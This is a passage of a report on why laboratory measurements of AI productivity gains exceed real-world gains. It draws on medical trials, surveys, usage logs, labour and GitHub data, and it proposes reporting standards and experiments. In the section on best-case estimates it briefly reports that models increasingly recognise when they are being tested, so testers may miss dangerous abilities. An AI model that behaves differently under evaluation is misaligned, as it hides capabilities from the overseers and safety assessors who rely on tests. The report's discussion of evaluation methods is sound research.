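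Language models change much faster than this. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 medical publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 84 were randomised trials. They measured the evaluation lag, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it:

evaluation lag = quarter of publication − release quarter of the newest model named

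The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to 18. Some increase was inevitable because a model family that is no longer updated gets one quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023, the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Switching to newer models offset about 56% of the growth in the lag.

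The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the choice of model rather than to the time trials take. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a discontinued family, meaning one with no release since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials tested models no older than other studies did. If slow research explained the gap, those trials should also have tested older models.

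This argument is weaker than it looks, because the measure hides much of the delay. Bin Tareaf and colleagues date each model family by its newest release at the time of publication, so a trial that used a 2024 version and came out in 2026 counts as a test of the 2026 version, if there was one. A model can also become outdated during a slow trial. If a team began testing ChatGPT in mid-2023, when it was current, and published in 2025, the trial would count among the 62%. Only 22 trials named a family still receiving updates, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that research time may play some part. Separating the two causes would require a record of which models were available when each trial started.

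Both causes affected the AI Consult trial. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since slower reasoning models might have responded after the officer had moved on. Enrolment took only 12 weeks. The journal received the paper in December 2025, about four and a half months after the last follow-up calls were due, and accepted it in June 2026. By then, the version of GPT-4o in the trial was about a year old. Analysis, writing and peer review took up most of that year, so an early preprint would have reduced the lag more than a shorter trial.

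How much a newer model would have changed the result depends on where the benefit was lost. OpenAI argued in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that the model was no longer the limiting factor. The reviewed alerts partly support this, since perfect advice would have improved at most 8% of them, while officers did not fully follow about 80%. But a better model might notice problems that GPT-4o missed, or give advice that is easier to act on. The trial is good evidence that sound advice on a screen isn't enough by itself, but much weaker evidence about how many treatment failures a current model would prevent.

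Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced. Penda can already connect a different model to AI Consult without rebuilding the software. It could also run a new model silently during real visits, as it did for the clinicians without access in the first study, and have doctors compare its alerts with the old model's. That would show within weeks whether the advice had improved, though not whether officers would follow more of it.

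## Surveys, usage logs and company records

Trials take a long time, and some developers now refuse to take part if they have to work without AI. Much of the recent evidence therefore comes from asking workers how much AI helps them, reading logs of their conversations with it, or looking for effects in pay, released software and company results. These sources cover ordinary use, often with fairly recent models. But they lack a randomly assigned group working without AI, so researchers have to estimate how the work would have gone without it. In general, the measured benefit is smaller when the measure is closer to the final outcome.

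### Workers' own estimates

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of respondents' work, meaning how much they, their team or their managers would care about the results. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

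Speed and value differ because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, like the analyst's optional analysis. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and does the other 36 hours of work as usual. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours. But if the website is worth only as much as 8 hours of ordinary work, then

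speed gain = (36 + 120) / 40 = 3.9

value gain = (36 + 8) / 40 = 1.1

METR adds that measuring speed can also understate the benefit if AI lets people do more valuable work than they could before. It considers value the better measure, but says it is harder for people to judge.

The answers about value weren't very consistent. METR worded two of the questions so that one answer should be roughly the inverse of the other, but the actual answers departed noticeably from that pattern. It also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could examine public results of their work in two cases, and in both it was confident that the person had overstated the gain. One other person seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspects that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

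METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the trial in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower, and this knowledge may have made their estimates more accurate or just more cautious. Looking back to March 2025, respondents as a whole estimated a gain of 1.3 times. That is close to what the developers in the trial believed at about that time, and well above what METR measured.

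The sample probably also over-represents people with strong views on AI. METR recruited through GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. But models have improved since the spring, and the respondents expected their gain in value to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary for that month. This suggests they believe the tools are useful, but it is weak evidence of how useful they are. Nobody had to pay, METR used an AI model to estimate the salaries, and much of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

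### Estimates from conversation logs

Usage logs record what people asked an AI to do, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) analyzed 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service. Anthropic's model Claude read each one and estimated how long the task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The estimated saving ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

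The times with and without AI are both guesses. To test the guesses for time without AI, Anthropic had Claude estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. The rank correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for developers who knew the projects. Claude can therefore tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, at least in software. But it tended to overestimate, which the correlation doesn't reflect, since doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. Anthropic had no comparable record of how long people spend on a task with AI.

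A log also leaves out work done after the conversation ends, such as the half hour a lawyer might spend looking up the cases Claude cited. Anthropic told Claude to allow for reviewing the output and for some work outside the chat, but Claude could see only the transcript. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat, a saving of 80%. Another 30 minutes of checking and repair would reduce the saving to 47%. Anthropic acknowledges that leaving out this work probably makes its estimates too high.

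The comparison with a professional can understate or overstate the time saved. Some users would have taken much longer than a professional, so AI saved them more time than estimated. Others, like the researcher with the website, would never have done the task, so AI saved them no time. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the savings may not apply to the rest of their work.

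Anthropic then used the estimates to calculate how much current models would raise American labour productivity if everyone adopted them over ten years:

total gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of wages × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

The result was 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would roughly double the recent rate. Any checking time missing from the logs makes this figure too high. If the 90-minute task takes 48 minutes with AI instead of 18, the logarithm of the speedup falls from 1.61 to 0.63, and the task's contribution to growth would fall by about 60%.

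In January, Anthropic (2026) corrected the calculation to account for tasks that Claude failed to complete. Claude again read the transcripts, this time to judge whether it had succeeded. On the chat service, it judged that it had succeeded at about 70% of tasks needing less than a high school education and 66% of those needing a college degree. The table also includes usage through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

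| Assumptions | Extra growth a year, chat | Extra growth a year, API |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Some tasks fail | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Some tasks fail, and slow tasks hold up the rest of the job | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

The last row allows for jobs in which one task can't replace another. A teacher may plan lessons faster with AI but still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. If workers could instead shift their time towards the tasks AI speeds up most, the estimate before correcting for failures would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

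The correction for failures still overstates the saving. Anthropic multiplied each task's time saving by its success rate, which counts a failed attempt as saving nothing when it actually wastes time. If the 90-minute task succeeds two times in three, this gives a saving of 53%. Including the time lost to failed attempts, as in the analyst's case, gives an expected time of 18 + 1/3 × 90, or 48 minutes, and a saving of 47%. With the extra half hour of checking on every attempt, the saving is only 13%. The success rates may also be too high, because a transcript doesn't show whether the user found a mistake the next day.

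However, the forecast assumes that neither the models nor people's skill in using them will improve for ten years. That assumption probably matters more than the others, and it makes the estimate too low.

Anthropic (2026) later reported that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside users' sessions, and presented the first results from a user survey it began in April. The survey covers the part of the work that the logs leave out, but it relies on the same kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

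### Danish pay and hours

If AI saves workers a lot of time, their employers might pay them more or need fewer hours from them. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) looked for such effects in Denmark. In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered its survey. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, such as accountancy, teaching and software development. The researchers linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly pay and hours.

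Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users. The difference was about 9% where the employer encouraged AI and 4% where it didn't. But these differences already existed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI can't have caused them. To remove them, Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in users' pay) − (change in non-users' pay)

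Measured this way, the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots every day, or of those who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged AI didn't change their hiring or layoffs compared with other workplaces.

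This is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay and employment by the end of 2024, but weak evidence about how much work people got done. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour a week. If employers passed half of a 2.8% gain on to workers, pay would rise by 1.4%, too little for the study to detect reliably. Recorded hours need not change either, since about 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Humlum and Vestergaard had companies' financial records only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether firms with more AI users produced more.

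The survey also found work that a timed experiment would miss. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbot use, and for roughly 17% of users whose employers did promote it. About 35% of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% still reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. An experiment that timed only chatbot users would count the time a student saved but not the teacher's extra work.

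Workers who chose to use chatbots already had slightly faster earnings growth than other workers before ChatGPT. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have slightly overstated AI's benefit, though the main estimates adjust for this. The method can also miss a benefit, because it cancels out anything that affects users and non-users equally. The records end before coding agents became common, and companies may need years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

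One change in the records was that chatbot users became more likely to switch occupations. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. AI may have helped them learn their new jobs, but people often change jobs for better pay, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI.

### Code written and software released

Programmers leave better records of their output than most workers do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many other developers in the year of adoption might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

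The table shows how much output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete is the 2022 version of Copilot, and the supervised agents are newer coding agents that work while the developer watches.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed to a project) | +11% | +65% |
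| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases of finished software | +10% | +20% |

The total increase, including the effect of agents that work unsupervised, is about 180% for commits and 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues calculated these totals by adding up separate estimates from different groups of developers, so they didn't observe the whole gain in any one group.

A bottleneck in the human work that follows coding probably explains the difference. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer reports hearing that developers can do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". But someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when the product is ready.

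Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor G and the human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The researchers chose the numbers in this formula to fit the autocomplete results. The exponents reflect an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives a factor of 1.54 for files under the formula. Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 1.30 for commits and finally 1.09 for releases, close to the observed 1.10.

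According to the formula, even unlimited AI-produced code would raise releases by only about 9% unless AI also helped with the later stages. Supervised agents did better than that, probably because they also help people prepare and review changes. The formula has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five results, so the close match isn't strong evidence for its exact form. But the general pattern of large gains in code and small gains in releases doesn't depend on the formula.

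The measured gains in coding could be too high. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, which inflates line counts, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To test for the timing problem, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of that rise may come from Docker making people more productive, so they treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. That is well below the 109% rise for supervised agents.

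The percentages also give a lot of weight to developers who write little code. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another goes from 50 to 55, their average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises by only 13%. In the study, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

The gain in releases could understate the benefit. A release counts once whether it fixes one bug or adds ten features, and the researchers could barely measure quality. They also saw only public projects, so they missed most of the software that companies write for their own use. The estimate for releases is less certain than the others because it excludes most developers, who had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tool.

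Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores to see whether people were using the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. They also found no increase in the use of new products in Google's app store or the Chrome extension store.

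Many of the extra apps may be bad, but people also have limited time for apps and may be slow to discover good ones. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart. Ratings and downloads also don't measure how much an app is worth to the people who use it. For example, an app built for a club of eight people may save them a lot of trouble but never get ten ratings.

### Reports from companies and executives

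AI developers should be among the first to benefit from their own tools, but in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's chief later said that using AI to help build newer AI systems was a major factor in its recent gains.

These statements could both be true. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its benefit, for the same reason that lines of code are a poor guide to releases. Steady progress can also hide a real benefit. If each improvement to a model is harder to find than the last, a lab may need AI's help just to maintain its pace. The chief may also have been describing more recent work. But a company that sells AI has an interest in saying its models are useful, and neither statement comes with a comparison to a similar lab working without AI.

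Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study in which about 90% of executives said that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. Executives who have spent heavily on AI have a reason to report success, so they are more likely to overstate the benefit than to deliberately understate it.

They could still miss gains as small as the analyst's 4% of the week. Improvements in quality are also easy to miss. If a support team uses AI to write clearer answers but charges customers the same and handles the same number of requests, its measured productivity doesn't change, even though customers are better off.

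The article's author, Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, also argues that layoffs attributed to AI make workers fear for their jobs, and that this fear cancels out some of the benefit. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews of American companies and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews in general. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive. This is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since an already struggling company may both cut jobs and have unhappy employees.

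## How evaluators should report the gap

### Best-case and expected estimates

How much an evaluator should correct a result for ideal conditions depends on who will use the result. A company choosing software needs the average gain across its own staff and tasks, counting failures and people who never open the tool. Someone judging whether a model could help build a weapon needs an estimate of the most that a capable and persistent user could plausibly get from the model.

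The same result can mislead a buyer and still be suitably cautious for a safety assessor. For the harder report in the worked example, at least one of ten AI drafts is usable 89% of the time. That figure would mislead a buyer, because an expert who has to read the drafts saves only one minute in 60. But if the task were a step towards building a weapon, it would be sensible for a safety assessor to plan for 89%, because an attacker may have weeks to read drafts and may be unable to do the step at all without AI.

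Rare successes also matter more to the safety assessor than to a buyer. Suppose 1% of novices who attempt something dangerous succeed without AI, and 2% succeed with it. A buyer would ignore a gain of one percentage point, but if 100 people tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 63% to 87%.

However, even a test under ideal conditions can produce an estimate below the best case. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies ("uplift" is the usual term in safety research for augmentation). One of them warned that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm doesn't rule out uplift on the others. The same person complained that people fail to distinguish how well users do with AI now from how well they would do after a few years of practice. Bengio and colleagues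 add that models have become more likely to recognise when they are in a test, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. A safety assessor should therefore report the upper end of the range and list the untested routes.

### What to report

Neither reader can use a headline figure without knowing the conditions behind it. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, gives the example of DAX, Microsoft's AI scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. Microsoft publicised an average saving of five minutes per appointment. In a study of 99 clinicians, DAX users' documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but they spent more time on records after hours. A randomised trial found that DAX cut note-writing time by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. Lobentanzer attributes part of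 the difference to Microsoft's figure covering the wider workflow, while the trial measured only time in the notes.

Eight details would let a reader judge most such claims. The examples in the table, taken from studies covered earlier, show how large each effect can be, but they aren't standard corrections for other results.

| What to report | Likely effect on the estimated benefit | A measured example |
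|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the inputs | Too high if users must write their own | Short chatbot tasks took 66 seconds with a pasted prompt and 102 with the user's own |
| How many outputs the researchers generated, discarded and edited | Too high if they discarded failures | One system's success rate on Erdős problems was 31.5% or 0.7%, depending on the count |
| Who selected the outputs | Too high if users are less skilled | Members of the public picked the right medical condition from a chatbot's suggestions little better than chance |
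| Which prompting and checking time counted | Too high if the clock skipped some | Checking some code suggestions took 3.3 seconds before acceptance, but 15.2 in total |
| Users' skill and training | Either direction | After coaching and software fixes, Kenyan clinicians left 20% of visits with a serious alert unresolved, down from 35% to 40% |
| What the comparison group could use | Too high if ordinary users have better tools | Rarely measured |
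| Model version and test dates | Usually too low for current models | The median randomised medical trial tested a model released 21 months earlier |
| Outcome measured | Usually too high if far from the final result | Coding agents raised lines of code by 741% and software releases by 20% |

An evaluator who can't measure how much a test condition changed the result can still say whether it probably raised or lowered it. Doing this for each condition is more useful than a general warning that results may differ in practice, because buyers can see which conditions apply to them. For example, a company whose staff always work from complete written briefs can ignore most of the correction for curated input.

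### A worked report

Suppose a software supplier announces that its report-writing assistant "cuts writing time by 70%". In its study, 40 analysts each wrote three reports unaided, averaging 60 minutes per report, and three others from an AI draft, averaging 18 minutes. The supplier then fills in the table.

| Detail | What the supplier did | Effect on the 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Its staff wrote the prompts | Too high by 6 minutes a report |
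| Outputs | It generated 200 drafts, discarded 80 as unusable and edited none | Too high, because users would also get the bad 40% |
| Selection | A senior analyst read every draft | Too high, because users need 10 minutes to recognise a bad draft |
| Time | It counted reading and correcting, but not a 2-minute wait | Too high by 2 minutes a report |
| Users | It recruited volunteers and trained them for two hours | Probably too high for new users, size unknown |
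| Comparison | The analysts started from a blank page, though many customers have templates that cut unaided time to 50 minutes | Too high for those customers |
| Model | It used a version released 14 months before publication | Probably too low, size unknown |
| Outcome | It timed the reports but didn't look for faults | Unknown |

An ordinary user would spend 6 + 2 + 18 = 26 minutes on a report if the draft is usable. If the draft is bad, the user would spend 6 + 2 + 10 = 18 minutes before starting again, for a total of 78 minutes. Since 60% of drafts are usable, the average is 0.6 × 26 + 0.4 × 78, or about 47 minutes, a saving of 22%.

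That figure depends on two things that vary between customers, which are whether they have templates and whether they can repair a bad draft. If repairs took 20 minutes, the savings would be:

| | User starts again after a bad draft | User repairs a bad draft |
|---|---|---|
| No templates | 22% | 49% |
| Templates | 14% | 38% |

The supplier could replace its slogan with something like "Trained volunteers finished reports in 70% less time when an expert had already screened the drafts. We expect reports to take 14% to 49% less time in ordinary use, depending on whether staff have templates and can repair bad drafts. We did not check the reports for faults."

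Even this range assumes that customers' prompts work as well as the supplier's. If the share of usable drafts fell to 40%, a customer with templates who started again after each bad draft would lose about a minute per report. The range covers differences between customers and isn't a confidence interval, so the supplier should separately report the uncertainty from having tested only 40 people.

### What existing guidelines cover

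Medical researchers have the most developed guidelines for this kind of reporting. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (2015) helps them judge how close a planned trial is to ordinary practice. They score nine aspects of the design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic): eligibility, recruitment, setting, organisation, flexibility in how staff deliver the treatment, flexibility in how closely patients must follow it, follow-up, primary outcome and primary analysis. The supplier's study would score low on recruitment, because it used volunteers, and on flexibility in delivery, because the analysts couldn't write their own prompts.

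The nine scores are more useful separately than as an average, because a trial with ordinary staff in their own office could score well overall even if an expert had screened every draft. Raters may also disagree. *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* describes the agreement between raters as good, but *Use of PRECIS ratings in the National Institutes of Health* reports agreement of only 0.05 to 0.31 across five trials, where 1 is perfect. This is a reason to prefer counts where they exist, since raters who disagree over whether a study deserves a 2 or a 3 for delivery can still agree that the supplier discarded 80 drafts.

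Three newer guidelines deal with AI in medicine. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) introduced DECIDE-AI for small early studies with real patients. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers studies using language models.

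| Detail | PRECIS-2 | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the inputs, and how | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs generated, discarded and edited | No | No | No | Partly |
| Who selected the outputs | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Prompting and checking time | No | No | No | No |
| Users' skill and training | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| What the comparison group could use | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
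| Model version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reporting guidelines cover curated input well. CONSORT-AI requires researchers to describe how they acquired and selected the input data, how they handled poor-quality data and how much expertise users needed. TRIPOD-LLM has one item on how researchers designed, curated and selected their prompts, and another on the initial and post-processed output. The second item should reveal editing, but not how many outputs the researchers discarded. The standard trial checklist requires a denominator for each analysis, but the denominator is the number of participants, so a trial report could account for every patient without mentioning the discarded outputs.

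None of the four has an item for the time users spend prompting and checking. TRIPOD-LLM has an item for computing resources, which includes the model's response time but not the user's time. While developing DECIDE-AI, Vasey and colleagues dropped two items on health economics, which many of the experts they consulted considered a separate kind of evaluation. User time may have seemed less important for software that reads scans, because nobody has to prompt it.

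DECIDE-AI comes closest to describing the user's work. It treats users as study participants alongside patients. Its items cover how often people used the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and how their performance changed with practice. It has no item on users' trust in the system, because there is no accepted way to measure it.

Researchers don't always follow reporting guidelines. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI guideline. The studies reported 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. This is weak evidence that the guideline failed, since nine of the studies were published before it. But reviews of language models give similar results. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer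 and Caregivers* covers eight studies. None reported its prompts in full, and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that kidney disease research often left out details of prompting.

Official guidance outside medicine is at an earlier stage. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), published in November, requests comments on a draft guide to uplift studies ("SI" stands for super intelligence). NIST, the American standards agency, is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, so the guide may still change. Another NIST draft (2026) covers only automated benchmarks, and the agency asked readers when these are more or less useful than other tests. After workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems in use, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies.

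Evaluators should also say what they mean by a field test. In a pilot programme, NIST (2025) defined field testing as human testers using an application in realistic settings. That definition would include a tester acting out a plausible request, even though nobody's real work depends on the answer.

### Problems in uplift studies

A complete reporting table can't correct a study that measured the wrong comparison. Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. Participant numbers ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies examined worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings may miss problems specific to company research.

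The control group causes several of these problems. AI is now part of search engines and office software, so "without AI" can mean many things, and people in the control group can easily open a chatbot in secret. If AI helps everyone who uses it by the same amount, then

measured gain = true gain × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose AI raises its users' scores by 20 points, but only 80% of the AI group use it and 30% of the control group cheat by using it too. The measured gain will be 10 points. Interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, lending participants restricted laptops, and letting people admit to cheating afterwards without losing their pay. Paying participants for good results makes a study more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

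The same formula helps separate efficacy from effectiveness. In the randomised trial of scribes that Lobentanzer describes, another product, Nabla, cut note-writing time by 9.5%, though physicians used the scribes in about a third of visits. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it saved roughly 29% where physicians used it. A hospital that expects similar uptake should plan for 9.5%. Wider use might bring the saving closer to 29%, but that figure could be too high, since the physicians presumably chose visits where they expected the scribe to help.

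The model can also change during a study. One interviewee's team found that the same model had begun refusing more requests while they were still planning their experiment. An update may make the comparison between groups unfair if some participants get it earlier than others. If everyone gets it at once, the comparison can still be fair, but the study measures a changing product. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version, which would make the result easier to interpret, although ordinary users would still get the updates.

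Participants' skill with AI raises a similar choice. Researchers can recruit people with a certain level of experience, train everyone, or give each group the same mix of experience levels. Training brings an estimate closer to the best case, and recruiting typical users brings it closer to the expected effect. Participants will still know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Researchers can at least keep the people who grade the results from knowing who had AI.

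Many published accounts leave out such details. One interviewee, describing what companies publish about their models, asked, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Some details are dangerous or commercially sensitive, so Paskov and colleagues propose giving fuller reports to a restricted group of readers. They also suggest shared libraries of tasks and standard control conditions to make studies easier to compare. These ideas come from experienced researchers, but the interviews can't show how well they would work.

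### Measuring usefulness directly

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a larger change, which is to make usefulness to people the main thing evaluators measure. They define utility as a change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the AI − capability before

Evaluators would first list the people affected and their goals, then choose measures for each goal, work out how the AI might change people's behaviour, and follow the results over time. For the hypothetical company with 5,000 engineers, the list includes security engineers, managers and the customers who use the software. A benchmark doesn't measure the effects on any of these people, and a time trial would probably cover only the programmers.

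The proposal's main strength is that it includes people's later ability to work without AI. Lobentanzer cites a trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, against 68.5% for those who had studied without it. A study that ended when the students finished their work would have missed this difference.

The formula can mislead, though, if "before" means an earlier date. Suppose junior engineers score 50 on a skills test, and a year later those with AI score 60, giving a utility of +10. If similar engineers without AI reached 65, the AI may have held the first group back by 5 points. Mondal and Bhardwaj also allow a comparison with unassisted ability at the same date. This is better, but someone who has relied on AI for a year may be worse without it than they would otherwise have been. A randomly chosen control group would solve both problems.

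Their evidence supports their account of the problem better than their proposed solution. They chose the 28 cases themselves, and several concern older prediction software, such as a tool for detecting sepsis, rather than generative AI. They also propose simulated users to make evaluation cheaper, but in the British trial of medical advice, simulated patients did much better than real people. Simulated users might help researchers find faults in a study's design, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested, but they can't yet replace real people in the final measurement.

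Under Lobentanzer's more modest proposal, an organisation would write down the benefit it expects from a tool before introducing it, minus the cost of human oversight, and later measure the result in the same units. This would stop a company from predicting hours saved and then reporting lines of code, but it wouldn't show what caused a change.

### Experiments that measure the gap

Researchers can measure the effect of ideal conditions by adding or removing one at a time. In the supplier's study, they could randomly assign analysts to four groups working on the same reports. If users start again after a bad draft, the figures above imply these results:

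| Group | Average time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 min | |
| Supplied prompt, screened draft | 18 min | 70% |
| Supplied prompt, first draft | 39 min | 35% |
| Own prompt, first draft | 47 min | 22% |

Screening the drafts would therefore account for 21 minutes of the gap, and prompting and waiting would account for 8. The evaluator should add the missing minutes rather than multiply percentage discounts. Removing the screening alone halves the saving, and counting prompting and waiting alone cuts it by about a fifth, from 70% to 57%. Multiplying those two discounts would give a saving of 29%, which is too high.

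In a real experiment, people's own prompts would probably also produce more bad drafts. Adding a fifth group that writes its own prompts but receives screened drafts would show whether screening matters more when the prompts are worse.

To measure the effect of expert selection, researchers could give novices and experts the same sets of ten drafts and also pick some drafts at random. Then

share of the selection benefit that novices get = (novices' success − random success) / (experts' success − random success)

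If a random pick is usable 20% of the time, a novice's pick 45% and an expert's 85%, novices achieve 25 of the 65 percentage points by which experts beat chance, or 38%. The researchers should also time both groups, since experts may choose better only because they read longer. In the British trial, participants chose little better than chance, but no doctors chose from the same conversations for comparison.

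Comparing a laboratory with a workplace is harder because the tasks differ, so each setting needs its own group without AI. If 200 people are enough to measure AI's effect in one setting, measuring the difference between two settings with the same precision takes about 800 in total, because the uncertainty in both effects adds up. Fewer people would be needed if the same people did both a set exercise and their own work, since differences between people would matter less.

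Evaluators can spread this work across staged trials. Vasey and colleagues describe a path from tests on stored data to small live studies and then large comparative trials, similar to the phases of drug testing. Developers can revise the software between rounds of early studies, then keep it unchanged for the large trials. Evaluators might test a coding assistant first on a set exercise, then on the same developers' own tasks, and finally across a whole department.

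The last stage may cost little if the company was going to introduce the tool gradually anyway. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once. If the company randomly assigns some teams to get the tool in January and the rest in April, the later teams serve as a control group for three months. Nobody has to give up a tool they already rely on, which should reduce the problem METR had with developers who refused to work without AI. But the comparison ends in April, so it can't measure slow effects such as lost skills, and the waiting teams may use other AI tools in the meantime.

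### Whether a discount transfers, and what trials cost

A discount measured in one field may be badly wrong in another. Programmers with Copilot took 56% less time on a set exercise, while METR's experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on their own projects. It would make no sense to subtract that difference of 75 percentage points from a laboratory result for medical notes. Discounts can differ even within one field. A trial of DAX and Nabla, which do the same job, found a clear time saving only for Nabla. Lobentanzer cites a study of 5,172 customer support workers whose productivity rose by 15% on average with AI. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers, so even a correct average would have overstated the gain for a team of veterans.

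This is a good argument against a universal discount, but a weaker one against using evidence from elsewhere, because evaluators who ignore that evidence usually accept the vendor's figure unchanged. The parts of an estimate transfer better than the total. A law firm can't assume that its saving will fall from 70% to 22% because the supplier's did, but it can expect prompting, checking and failed drafts to take time, and measure how long each takes on a few dozen of its own documents. The American energy trials showed that randomised evidence from elsewhere can also be a better guide than a non-randomised local study.

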